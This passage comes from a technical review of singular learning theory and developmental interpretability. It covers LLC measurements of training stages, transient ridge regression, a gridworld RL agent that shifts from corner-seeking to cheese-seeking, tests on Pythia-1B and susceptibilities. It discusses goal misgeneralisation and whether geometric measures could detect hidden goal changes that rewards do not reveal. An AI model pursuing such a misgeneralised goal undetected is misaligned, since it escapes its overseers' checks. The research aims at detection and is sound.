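which is large if that vector fits the pairs seen so far. On the training distribution, no method has a lower expected loss. But it does badly on vectors that are not on the list. Its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as M grows, because a long list begins to resemble the overall distribution from which its vectors came.

When training ended, models with M up to 128 behaved as if they had memorised the list, and those with M of 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. The models with M of 182 and 256 were somewhere in between.

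For M between 16 and 128, the loss on new vectors first fell towards the level of ridge regression and then rose again as the model specialised. At one point in training, the model with M = 64 used a general method that the finished model no longer used. Panwar and colleagues (2024) had already observed this pattern, and Carroll and colleagues call it "transient ridge".

To see whether the models' behaviour on familiar problems changed in the same way, Carroll's team recorded the outputs of every checkpoint of every model on the same 512 sequences. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. They gave the analysis no information about the two methods, but its second direction corresponded closely to the difference between them. Models with small M moved straight towards the memorising method. The larger M was, the more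 a model's path first bent towards ridge regression. The first two directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, so the models also differed in many ways that these directions don't capture.

The researchers explain the paths as a changing tradeoff between loss and complexity. When M is small, memorising has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, so the model should go straight to memorising. At intermediate M, memorising still has the lower loss but now has the higher LLC, so the model should learn ridge regression first and switch to memorising later. At large M, memorising's advantage in loss is so small that the switch should come very late. If the LLCs differ by 20, for example, the two leading terms of the free-energy formula would put the switch near 20,000 examples for a loss gap of 0.01, and near 250,000 for a gap of 0.001.

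Carroll and colleagues checked the two quantities in this explanation. The gap in loss between the methods shrank as M grew. The estimated LLC of the memorising models rose with M and passed that of the ridge models at about the point where the indirect paths began. Both results agree with the prediction, but the LLC stopped rising once M exceeded 32. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that the models beyond that point had memorised the list imperfectly.

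They also measured the LLC only in finished models, so the value for ridge regression comes from models that still behaved that way at the end of training. A model that behaves the same way partway through training and then changes might have a different LLC. The experiment therefore supports the proposed tradeoff but doesn't show that it caused the change in any one run.

The transformers with M of 362 or more never abandoned ridge regression, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. For any finite M, memorising has at least a slightly lower loss, so a Bayesian learner with enough data should always switch to it. The transformers may have trained for too short a time, lacked the capacity to memorise so many vectors, or lost some of their ability to change. Or a different principle may determine which solution SGD reaches. Carroll and colleagues leave the question open.

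Even so, this is stronger evidence about the effect of data than the attention-head measurements, because the researchers controlled M. The diversity of the data affected both which solutions the model passed through and which one it kept. That conclusion does not depend on the free-energy explanation.

### An agent that changes its goal

The experiments above concern prediction, but the question about values is easier to pose for an agent that acts. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards for its actions, and training adjusts its weights to increase those rewards. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends singular learning theory to this setting by replacing the loss with the regret, G(w), which is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy.

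Bayesian inference requires probabilities, and a reward is not a probability. The researchers therefore adopt an established convention from control theory, in which probability is proportional to exp(−cost), and use regret as the cost. This gives

posterior(w) ∝ exp(−n · Gₙ(w)) · prior(w),

where n is the number of recorded episodes and Gₙ is the regret estimated from them.

The estimate needs a correction because the episodes came from earlier versions of the agent, and a different policy would have acted differently. The researchers multiply each episode's regret by the ratio of the probability that the new policy would take the recorded actions to the probability that the old one would. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the calculation doesn't require a model of the environment.

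With these definitions, the leading terms of the free energy are provably n · G + λ · log n. As with loss, the posterior can favour a simple policy over a better but more complex one until n / log n exceeds the difference in LLC divided by the difference in regret. The proof requires that no possible episode earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds when actions have predictable effects, but usually fails when outcomes depend on chance, because a lucky episode can earn more than the best expected reward.

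The test environment was an 11-by-11 grid in which a mouse looked for cheese. The mouse received a reward of 1 when it reached the cheese, discounted according to the number of steps it took. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes, and in the other 60% it was equally likely to be anywhere. There were only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

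Most agents in this experiment passed through three phases. At first they moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Next they headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. Finally they took a shortest path to the cheese itself. The researchers identified these phases from the policy alone, without using the LLC, which avoids one weakness of the language-model study.

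Over 25 training runs, the LLC averaged about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, with standard deviations of about 6, 47 and 85. Regret fell in steps as the LLC rose in steps, while the overall size of the weights increased steadily. A statistical test ruled out that the LLC was simply a linear function of the regret.

The change from the second phase to the third, when the agent stops seeking the corner and starts seeking the cheese, is the closest these experiments come to a change of values. The training data determine whether it happens. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the agent learns to go to the corner and still goes there when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. If the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, nothing favours the corner, and the agent skips the corner-seeking phases.

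The data mix also affects the timing. Let α be the share of episodes in which the cheese can be anywhere, and γ the factor by which each extra step reduces the reward. The number of training steps from the first phase to the second was close to

−180 + 688 · α + 15 / (1 − γ).

For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the formula gives about 990 steps, and raising α to 0.7 adds about 70. It accounted for 99% of the variation. The formula directly relates the training mix to the timing of a stage, but it did not come from the LLC, and the researchers fitted it to observed runs rather than deriving it from theory. Under some settings, such as α = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, the agents skipped the second phase.

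When the cheese is in the corner, the second-phase and third-phase policies both have zero regret, so a tester could not tell from the rewards in these episodes which goal the agent had. The researchers therefore estimated the LLC using only these episodes, to see whether the estimate would change when the goal did.

An earlier version of the study presented this as one of its main results. Across 23 models with slightly different settings, the average LLC on these episodes was about 103 in the second phase and 246 in the third. The standard deviation in the third phase was 149, so the two ranges overlapped considerably. The revision of November 2026 moved the test to an appendix. According to the appendix, the change of goal often appeared as a spike or an abrupt change of slope in the LLC curve, but the estimates varied much more, both within and between runs, than those based on all episodes.

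The LLC registered the change in many runs but was not yet a reliable detector. Behaviour can also differ when regret is equal, because there are usually several shortest paths to the corner and an agent could change which one it prefers. Part of the change in the LLC might reflect a change in preferred path rather than the new goal.

### Ordered learning without the LLC

Researchers have also found regular sequences of learning with more familiar tools. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 91 short tasks to follow nine language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", while others combined simple steps, such as making that change and then writing the word in capitals.

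The models first passed a fixed accuracy level on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. Copying came first, followed by many simple operations on text, and multistep arithmetic came near the end. Combined tasks mostly came after the tasks that made them up. The models included one trained mainly on natural language and one whose training emphasised code, so a moderate difference in the data need not change the order much.

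This is compatible with the regression experiments, in which data diversity changed the whole path, because Liu and colleagues tested basic skills that are useful for almost any large collection of text. Carroll and colleagues varied the number of regression problems from one to many thousands, and this changed which solution was worth learning.

The agreement between models also depends on how learning is defined, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned at a fraction of each model's own best score instead of at a fixed accuracy. Models tend to reach a fixed accuracy early on easy tasks, so the order may partly reflect task difficulty. They also placed all the tasks a model never learned together at the end of its order, so models that failed at the same tasks would appear to agree on when those tasks emerged.

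Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, uses the training data to explain the order of the stages. He trained transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar to predict the last token of each sentence from all the earlier ones. The grammar replaces a starting symbol with two or three others, then does the same to every new symbol, for three rounds in all. Even when every symbol splits into three, the grammar can produce about 10¹⁶ sentences, far too many to memorise.

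The loss fell in steps, and Parley could calculate the loss at each plateau from the grammar. Each plateau corresponds to the best prediction possible with a certain amount of the sentence's structure. The transformer first predicted the last token from only the one or two before it, using the statistics of token pairs and triples. Later it used wider parts of the sentence. It learned the correlations between the last token and earlier parts of the sentence in order of strength, starting with the strongest. The small language model of Hoogland and colleagues similarly began with bigrams and then learned longer sequences.

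This account explains why one stage precedes another, which an LLC curve alone does not show. But Parley knew the entire grammar, and nobody has a comparable description of ordinary text. He also does not establish how much data a transformer needs to reach each stage, so the calculation gives the order and loss of each stage but not when it occurs in training.

Hoogland and colleagues argue that the LLC's advantage is that researchers can use it without knowing in advance what to look for. Liu and colleagues needed a list of tasks, and Parley needed a grammar. This would matter for values, because nobody has a complete list of the values a model might acquire. But an LLC curve does not identify what has changed. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large changes to produce separate plateaus, so a small change in a model's aims could easily escape notice.

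### Are the stages phase transitions?

Researchers use "phase transition" strictly for a Bayesian posterior's move from one region of weights to another as the amount of data grows, and more loosely for any rapid change during training. The gridworld study uses both senses but reserves "Bayesian phase transition" for the strict one. Hoogland and colleagues mostly write about developmental stages, and expect the changes in larger models to be more gradual.

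The objection to the stronger term is that gradient descent can produce a long plateau followed by a rapid improvement without any change in the posterior. Consider a model whose output is the product of two weights, u and v, with a target of 1 and a loss of (1 − uv)²/2. If the weights start out equal, the output s = uv changes at the rate

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s),

where t is training time. The solution is an S-shaped curve. Starting from s = 0.0001, the output stays below 0.1 for about 3.5 units of time, then rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in the next 2.2. The data are the same throughout, so the posterior is too. The output rises slowly at first only because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, and both begin near zero.

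An account based on the posterior and one based on the dynamics of gradient descent can both predict that complex solutions follow simple ones, so a rising LLC is not enough to distinguish them either. Deep linear networks, for example, learn increasingly complex approximations of their data in a series of steps, and researchers can explain this from the dynamics of gradient descent.

The best evidence linking SGD to Bayesian inference comes from systems small enough to study under both. The autoencoders of Chen and colleagues switched rapidly between solutions under Bayesian inference as well as under SGD. In the regression experiments, differences in loss and LLC correctly indicated when a temporary solution would appear. These results suggest that the two processes favor some of the same solutions, but neither result shows that every sudden change in training corresponds to a switch in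 the posterior.

There is also evidence that training differs from Bayesian learning. The transformers trained on many regression problems never moved from ridge regression to another solution, and the typical Bayesian transition does not explain the stages in which the LLC fell. Carroll and colleagues propose that training follows some principle of "dynamic internal model selection" that depends on both loss and the LLC, but they do not claim to know its exact form.

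A more direct test would be to sample a transformer's posterior at increasing amounts of data and compare the order of its solutions with the order in which SGD reaches them. Developers don't need the answer to find when a past change happened. To forecast a change, they would need to know how the number of training steps corresponds to the number of examples in the free-energy formula, which is still unknown.

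## Do the measurements hold in larger pretrained models?

The language models whose LLC curves showed separate stages had only a few million weights, and the researchers who studied them had helped to develop the method. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a test by three computer scientists outside that group, at the University of California, Los Angeles. They studied Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights and 154 public checkpoints. They asked whether the components that matter most for a task are also the ones whose weights the loss constrains most tightly, and whether the two properties change at the same time.

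### A circuit found without geometry

The task was to complete strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ), with four types of bracket and up to 16 levels of nesting. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. A simple program can do this with a stack, a list of open brackets that grows and shrinks at one end. The researchers therefore knew what a correct solution has to track at every position.

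Pythia-1B is only moderately good at predicting closing brackets. Where one came next, the fully trained model ranked the correct one first about 60% of the time. In most of its errors, it ranked an opening bracket first, which is usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues looked for the circuit by intervening on the model, without using any geometry. They mainly used ablation, which means setting a component's output to zero and measuring how much the predictions change. They ablated each of the 144 components (eight attention heads and one MLP in each of 16 layers), then restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of its preference for the correct closing bracket. Based on further tests, they assigned 26 components to five steps of the computation: encoding the current token, updating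 the stack, finding the type of bracket needed, choosing the matching closing bracket, and adjusting the final prediction.

They then tested this account on new strings. When they removed the directions that encode the stack from the outputs of the stack-updating components, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence that the model uses the stack information and does not merely contain it.

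### Curvature and what lies beyond it

The geometric measurements begin with a change u to the weights of one component. Let K(u) be the resulting change in the model's predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For small changes,

K(u) ≈ ½ · uᵀFu.

The matrix F is the Fisher information, which describes how steeply K rises in each direction. For a single weight, F is a number. If F = 100, changing the weight by 0.01 gives K = 0.005, and changing it by 0.02 gives K = 0.02. The Fisher trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

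A checkpoint from the middle of training is usually on a slope of the ordinary loss. Using K instead avoids this problem because K is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum of K. The drawback is that K depends on the chosen inputs but not on the correct answers. It measures how tightly the model's current predictions constrain the weights, whether or not those predictions are right.

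If K were exactly quadratic, the LLC estimate for a component would be the formula for a single weight summed over all directions:

½ · Σ nβ·μᵢ / (nβ·μᵢ + γ),

where μᵢ is the curvature in direction i, β the inverse temperature and γ the localization strength. The result depends on the ratio nβ/γ. When the ratio is small, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace. When it is large, every direction with a curvature well above γ/nβ adds about ½, so the estimate is roughly half the number of constrained directions. With a ratio of 1,000, for example, directions with curvatures of 10, 0.001 and 0.00001 add about 0.5, 0.25 and 0.005.

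A real network's loss is not exactly quadratic, so the estimate also needs corrections. For draws spread evenly around the checkpoint, displacements u and −u are equally likely, so the cubic terms cancel and the first correction grows with the fourth power of the distance. Any estimate from draws close enough to the checkpoint is therefore a function of curvature plus corrections, and the dispute is over how much the corrections matter.

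Ji and colleagues measured them in a region where the predictions barely changed, with a KL divergence of at most 0.02 and a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points. At a ratio of 10,000, the correction was typically 0.03% of the estimate. In this region, then, one could calculate almost all of the LLC estimate from the Fisher information, a much older quantity.

In theory, the estimate should level off at the true LLC as nβ grows, but in Pythia-1B it did not. Between ratios of 10,000 and 1,000,000, each tenfold increase multiplied the curvature-based estimate by about four, because no gap separated the curvatures of constrained directions from those of free ones. The estimate therefore depends on where the researcher sets the threshold. Cullen and colleagues found a similar dependence in a much smaller network, where the estimate for one trained model shifted systematically with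 γ.

### Where geometry and ablation agree

At the last checkpoint, the rank correlation between a component's LLC estimate and the effect of ablating it was 0.64. It was 0.51 among attention heads and 0.80 among MLPs, so the correlation isn't only due to differences between the two kinds of component. But these estimates used a ratio of just 10, and they ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997. The result therefore supports curvature as a sign of importance but doesn't separately support the LLC.

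On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and it was slightly negative among attention heads. The natural sample had 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the artificial one, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for natural text.

The figures also depend on how one perturbs the weights. In their main measurement, Ji and colleagues scaled each change in proportion to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. When they instead used changes of the same absolute size everywhere, the correlations were 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. Unlike the true LLC, these estimates evidently depend on the units of the weights. The fall on natural text is a reason for caution about generalising from one artificial task, though its size partly reflects how the weights were perturbed.

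To study timing, the researchers compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints, after adjusting for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. They used three geometric measures: the Fisher trace; the count of constrained directions, which is the estimate at a ratio of a million; and the "gain Fisher", which is the curvature of K as one scales a component's whole output up or down. The table shows the median rank correlations between changes in each measure and changes in ablation effects.

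| Measure | Own ablation effect, all 144 components | Own ablation effect, 26 circuit components | Median ablation effect across the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace correlated with a component's own effect barely more strongly than with the median effect across the model, so most of the 0.51 correlation seems to reflect a shared trend. The trace fell in every component, typically by a factor of about nine, and rose again late in training. It did contain some information specific to each component, because its correlation with the effect of a random other component was only 0.26.

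The count is more specific to each component, but it hardly tracked the circuit components' growing importance. Ji and colleagues suggest that these components grew stronger along directions that the loss already constrained. Suppose a component's output is s · θ, where θ is a weight and s a fixed scale. Making s ten times larger makes the effect of ablation a hundred times larger, but the loss still constrains just one direction. Since most of the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, this result mainly concerns the growth of existing structure and is weaker evidence about the first few thousand steps, when much of the structure may have appeared.

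The high figures for the gain Fisher are unsurprising, because it is close to a small ablation, and ablation turns a component's output all the way down. The gain Fisher is still useful as a measure of importance that does not require choosing a replacement for the output.

A component's geometry may also change because of changes elsewhere in the model. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that combined weights from an earlier and a later checkpoint. They found that the late rise in the Fisher trace came from changes in the layers that supply a component's input. Changes to the component's own weights alone would typically have lowered the trace. Someone who uses the Fisher trace to date a structure could therefore be dating a change in an earlier layer.

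Because of redundancy, a search that examines one component at a time could also miss a structure that several components share. At step 32,000, ablating all eight heads of the first layer together reduced the model's preference for the correct closing bracket by 2.80, while the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to 0.08. Across training, the summed Fisher traces of these heads followed the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not their joint effect (0.03).

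### How far SGLD moves the weights

Ji and colleagues used their own sampling methods for the results above because plain SGLD moved the weights too far. They tested plain SGLD on five components and the whole model at four checkpoints, using the settings of the standard library for LLC estimation. These included γ = 100 and 160 steps of size 0.00001 or 0.0001.

At the smaller step size, noise alone moves each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.04. The chains ended with the weights displaced by about three times their typical size at this step size and about seven times at the larger one. None of the 48 chains at either step size ended in the region where predictions were preserved.

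Ji and colleagues had earlier measured every component at every checkpoint with even weaker localization. When they varied the whole finished model with this setting, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the loss of about 10.8 for a model that gives every token the same probability. Such samples provide little information about the region around a trained solution, because the perturbed model has lost nearly everything it learned.

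Stronger localization does not solve the problem. Keeping displacements to a twentieth of the typical weight would require a γ of about 700,000. At that strength, the draws reflect almost nothing but the pull towards the checkpoint, with little influence from the loss gradient. Ji and colleagues conclude that one has to explicitly restrict the draws to the region where predictions hold.

At the smaller step size, the standard settings also gave negative estimates in at least 21 of the 24 cases. The narrow task is probably part of the reason, as with data-refined estimates. A broad sample of the training data should produce fewer negative estimates, but it would not reduce the displacement, which came from the noise.

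The test covered plain SGLD, but some later studies use the version with adaptive steps, which had done best in deep linear networks. When Hitchcock and Hoogland tried both on individual attention heads, the adaptive version gave more consistent LLC curves across step sizes. It returned no number when the step was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong value. Researchers would still have to report the displacement and the change in predictions to check that the draws stayed close to the checkpoint, because a consistent curve doesn't prove that they did.

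### LLC estimates and compression

Nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model, so researchers need another way to check their estimates. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared these estimates with how coarsely a model's weights can be rounded before its predictions get much worse. The team, from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, is part of the research community that developed the tools.

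The connection comes from the volume law. If a model has d weights and one rounds each to a grid with spacing h, every grid cell has a volume of about h^d. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume of about ε^λ. Setting the two equal gives the number of bits needed per weight:

log₂(1/h) ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

A model with a lower LLC should therefore tolerate a coarser grid. Urdshals and colleagues also prove a related theorem about two-part codes, which first describe a model and then use it to describe n examples. They show that some two-part code is, to leading order, λ · log n longer than the best possible code, which is based on the true distribution of the data. The step from this theorem to rounding is less rigorous, because a grid cell can have the right volume and still extend outside the low-loss region.

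They tested the prediction on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For each checkpoint, they found the fewest levels they could round the weights to without raising the loss by more than 0.5. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, this number increased almost linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect straight line).

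Both quantities rise during training, which makes this fit weaker evidence of a link between them. Urdshals and colleagues report that plotting the number of levels against the training step alone gives a similar curve. Ji and colleagues found that a shared trend explained much of the correlation they measured, and the same could be true here.

The LLC values are also far too small for the formula, in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. An LLC of 300 in a model with 6.9 billion weights would imply about 0.00000004 bits per weight at a tolerance of 0.5. The formula leaves out a constant that could account for the total number of bits needed, but not for a noticeable change between checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues themselves list unrealistic values among the serious problems with current practice, along with sensitivity to β and gaps in the theory of SGLD.

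Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. With weight matrices approximated by smaller ones, the trend flattened late in training for the largest model. Adding noise of equal size to all weights gave mixed results, and removing attention heads produced curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

The experiment shows that, in models of this size, the estimates are related to how well the models withstand changes to their weights. But SGLD and rounding both perturb the weights, so some agreement is likely even if the estimate is not close to the true LLC. The estimates also can't show what a model has learned, because there is no known circuit to compare them with. In the models with 160 million weights or more, the LLC rose smoothly over these checkpoints, without the plateaus that separated the stages in smaller models.

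### Which earlier results are at risk

The criticism of the sampler does not undermine the results from deep linear networks, because the estimates there matched known exact values. It also does not affect the finding that the diversity of regression problems determines which solution a transformer keeps, because the researchers observed this in the models' behaviour.

The findings about stages in small transformers are only partly in doubt. Ji and colleagues did not test those models, and how far SGLD moves from a checkpoint depends on the step size, the length of the chain and the size of the weights. The changes in bigram prediction and attention happened regardless of how SGLD behaved, so their match with the LLC curve stands as an observation. The explanation that a rising curve means a more complex solution may not hold. If the draws strayed far from the checkpoints, the curve measured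 how much damage large perturbations did, which the free-energy formula does not cover. The same applies to comparisons between attention heads, although ablation supported some of those.

Estimates for individual components of large language models are more likely to be affected by the problem, because Ji and colleagues found it at that scale. Susceptibilities also rely on averages over samples drawn near a checkpoint, so they need the same check.

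Draws that stray can still be informative. Ji and colleagues tracked how well a linear readout could recover the distance to the most recent open bracket from the model's internal signals. The long-range SGLD estimates followed the readout's performance over training, with a correlation of 0.46, and no local measure did. But changes in the two between neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.02, so the estimates would have been little help in dating when the information appeared.

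### Can geometry identify a computation?

For single components, Ji and colleagues found little beyond curvature that was specific to a component's role. The fourth-order correction mostly followed a trend across the whole model. Two pairs of components, however, can have identical Fisher information and still differ in how much a change to one component alters the model's response to the other. This interaction correlated with the part of a joint ablation's effect that separate ablations could not explain, even after adjusting for the Fisher information. The correlation was 0.14 to 0.16 on three new sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The effect is small, but it is the study's clearest evidence that geometry beyond curvature is related to circuits.

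One experiment did connect the geometry to a particular computation, the choice of closing bracket. The researchers varied the weights of a head in the second-to-last layer and recorded how its output changed. They then kept only the part of each change that lay along three directions encoding that choice. These reproduced 67% of the effect on the model's predictions, whereas 94 random directions reproduced less than 4%. On natural text, the same three directions reproduced only 5%.

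The experiment worked because the researchers already knew which three directions to examine. An LLC estimate or a Fisher trace measured on bracket strings can show that a component matters for those strings, but it can't distinguish a component that tracks the stack from one that writes the answer. Researchers can link the component to brackets only because they chose bracket strings as inputs. For a value that nobody has described, they would have neither the directions nor an obvious set of inputs, so they would have to compare a component's responses across many kinds of data.

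## Susceptibilities: how a model responds to a change in its data

Physicists study a magnet by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring how much its magnetisation changes. The change per unit of field is the magnetic susceptibility, and it depends on how the magnet's atoms interact.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to neural networks in *Structural Inference*. They replace the field with a slight change in the training data, and the magnetisation with a property of the network, such as the loss when only one attention head's weights vary. Comparing a head's responses to many changes in the data could show what the head does before anyone has identified a circuit.

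### Definition

Let q be the training distribution and q′ a probe distribution, such as computer code. Mixing a share h of the probe into the training data gives

qₕ = (1 − h) · q + h · q′.

With h = 0.1, for example, 10% of the examples come from the probe. Because the loss is an average over data, the loss on the mixture is

Lₕ(w) = L(w) + h · ΔL(w),

where ΔL(w) is the loss on the probe minus the loss on the original data. The new loss gives a new localized posterior around the same checkpoint.

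An observable φ(w) is any function of the weights that one wants to track. Write ⟨φ⟩ₕ for its average under the new posterior. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average starts to change as h increases from zero, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩ₕ/dh, at h = 0.

A negative χ means that adding a little of the probe data lowers the average of φ.

### Why the estimate needs no retraining

The definition seems to require a new posterior for every probe, but the original posterior is enough. The derivation has four steps.

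1. Changing the data multiplies the posterior weight of each setting w by exp(−nβ · h · ΔL(w)). For small h, this factor is about 1 − nβ · h · ΔL(w).
2. The new average of φ is the reweighted sum divided by the new total weight. With ⟨·⟩ for averages under the original posterior, this gives ⟨φ⟩ₕ ≈ (⟨φ⟩ − nβh · ⟨φ · ΔL⟩) / (1 − nβh · ⟨ΔL⟩).
3. Dividing by 1 − x is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 + x when x is small. Dropping terms in h² leaves ⟨φ⟩ₕ ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh · (⟨φ · ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩).
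4. The last bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Subtracting ⟨φ⟩ and dividing by nβh gives

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL].

The new data lower the probability of weight settings that do worse than average on the probe. The average of φ therefore falls if φ is high at those settings, and stays the same if φ is unrelated to performance on the probe.

Physicists call this result the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, note that it also has a long history in Bayesian statistics. With it, researchers can use one set of draws around a checkpoint to predict the response to many different changes in the data.

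### A worked example

For a model with one weight, a loss of L(w) = w²/2, nβ = 100 and no localization term, the posterior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/100, so the average loss is 0.005. The probe's loss is three times as large, 3w²/2, so ΔL(w) = w². The observable is the original loss, w²/2.

For a normal distribution with mean 0, the covariance of w²/2 and w² is the square of the variance, here 0.0001. The susceptibility is therefore −0.0001. Multiplying it by nβ · h = 10 gives a predicted change of −0.001 for h = 0.1, so the average loss should fall from 0.005 to 0.0040.

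The exact answer follows from the loss on the mixture, which is 1.2 · w²/2. The variance falls to 1/120, and the average of the original loss falls to 1/240, or about 0.00417. The average falls because the probe data keep the weight closer to zero, which is also the best value for the original data.

The prediction has the right direction but overstates the fall by 20%, compared with only 2% for h = 0.01. For h = 0.5, it gives an average loss of zero, while the true value is 0.0025. A susceptibility is reliable for small changes in the data, but for large ones it gives at best the direction of the effect.

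### Responses of single components

To study one attention head, Baker and colleagues use the increase in the overall loss when only that head's weights vary:

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) · [L(w) − L(w*)].

Here C is the component, u stands for all weights outside it, and u* for their trained values. The Dirac delta δ restricts the average to settings where u equals u*. In practice, this means freezing the rest of the network, as with the weight-refined LLC.

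Multiplying the average increase in loss over draws of the head's weights by nβ gives the estimate of the head's refined LLC. Baker and colleagues therefore describe the susceptibility as a kind of "rate of change" of the LLC. That description is loose because the observable still uses the original loss after the data change. In the worked example, the LLC is 1/2 on both the original data and the mixture, since both losses are quadratic in one weight, but nβ times the average original loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.417. So a nonzero susceptibility does not imply that the LLC would differ on the new data.

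Elliott and Murfet examine which features of the loss landscape a susceptibility reflects. They analyse a loss that is roughly quadratic near its minimum, with smaller cubic terms, and argue that patterns in the susceptibilities of the loss come from the cubic terms. They take the patterns that Baker and colleagues found as direct evidence of such terms.

The worked example suggests that this inference is too strong. Its loss has no cubic term, yet the susceptibility is not zero, because the probe's loss curves more steeply than the training loss. Elliott and Murfet's formula includes a term for this difference in curvature, which averages to zero over the training data but can be nonzero for a particular example. Ji and colleagues found that curvature accounted for almost all of the LLC estimate close to a checkpoint of Pythia-1B, so it may also explain much of the pattern in susceptibilities.

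### From single tokens to any change in the data

The smallest change in the data is to give more weight to one token y after one context x. Write ℓ_xy(w) for the loss on that token. The per-token susceptibility of component C is

χ_xy = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L].

The susceptibility for a probe distribution is the average of the per-token values over that distribution, so these values determine the response to every other first-order change. For example, if a head's values average −0.02 on code and 0.01 on legal text, a probe with equal amounts of each has a susceptibility of −0.005. The values average to zero over the training distribution, because mixing in more of the same data leaves the distribution unchanged.

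The observable can also be the loss on a single example instead of a component's loss. The susceptibility is then essentially a Bayesian influence function, which measures how one example affects the loss on another.

### What the sign means

Suppose that four draws of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The loss on a particular token, minus the overall loss, rises by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The covariance between these two sets of increases is 0.02, and the susceptibility is its negative, −0.02. The changes to the head that raise the overall loss most also make this token especially hard to predict, which suggests that the head helps to predict it.

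Baker and colleagues therefore interpret a negative value as the head "expressing" the continuation. A positive value means the token becomes easier to predict, relative to other tokens, when changes to the head raise the overall loss. They interpret this as the head "suppressing" the continuation, perhaps by favouring another token.

The second label can mislead, because a positive susceptibility may mean only that the component helps less than usual. A component's susceptibilities average to zero over the training data, so unless all are zero, some must be positive even if the component helps predict every token. Suppose two tokens are equally common, and damage to a head raises the loss on the first by 3 for every 1 on the second. The head helps predict both, but the loss on the second rises by less than the average of 2, so the head's susceptibility for the second token is positive.

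Other researchers had classified neurons as promoting or suppressing tokens, based on their direct effects on the model's output. In a preliminary comparison, Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between that classification and the sign of the susceptibility. One would need another test, such as ablation, to show that a head opposes a continuation.

### The response matrix

Calculating susceptibilities for many tokens and components gives a table, called the response matrix, with one row per token and one column per component.

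Elliott and Murfet illustrate susceptibilities with a simulated magnet whose internal layout they knew. The magnet was a 20-by-20 grid of atoms, each pointing up or down, with neighbours tending to align. A wall separated two of its three regions, and both bordered the third. They chose two atoms in each region and calculated how each atom's direction covaried with the magnetisation of every region. Each atom covaried most with its own region, with values between about 25 and 41. Covariances across the wall were only about 0 to 1. Someone who saw only these covariances could have worked out which regions were connected.

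In a similar simulation, a wall with a small gap divided the magnet into two halves. At a moderate temperature, an atom's covariance with its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the other half. Near the temperature at which the whole magnet begins to align, this ratio fell towards 1, making the wall hard to detect. The parameter β plays the role of temperature in a network's posterior, so a poor choice of β could hide structure there too.

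A network's response matrix can have hundreds of thousands of rows, and researchers summarise it with a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of terms. Each term has a strength s, a number aᵢ for every token and a number bⱼ for every component, and it adds s · aᵢ · bⱼ to the entry for token i and component j. The term pairs a direction in the data, which is a weighting of the tokens, with a group of components that respond to it.

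For example, suppose that two heads have these susceptibilities for three tokens:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | −2 | −1 |
| Token B | −4 | −2 |
| Token C | 6 | 3 |

One term describes the whole table. Its direction in the data weights A, B and C in the proportions −1, −2 and 3, contrasting A and B with C. The first head responds twice as strongly as the second. In a real matrix, researchers hope that a few terms capture most of the pattern and that each corresponds to something recognisable, such as repeated phrases and the heads that continue them.

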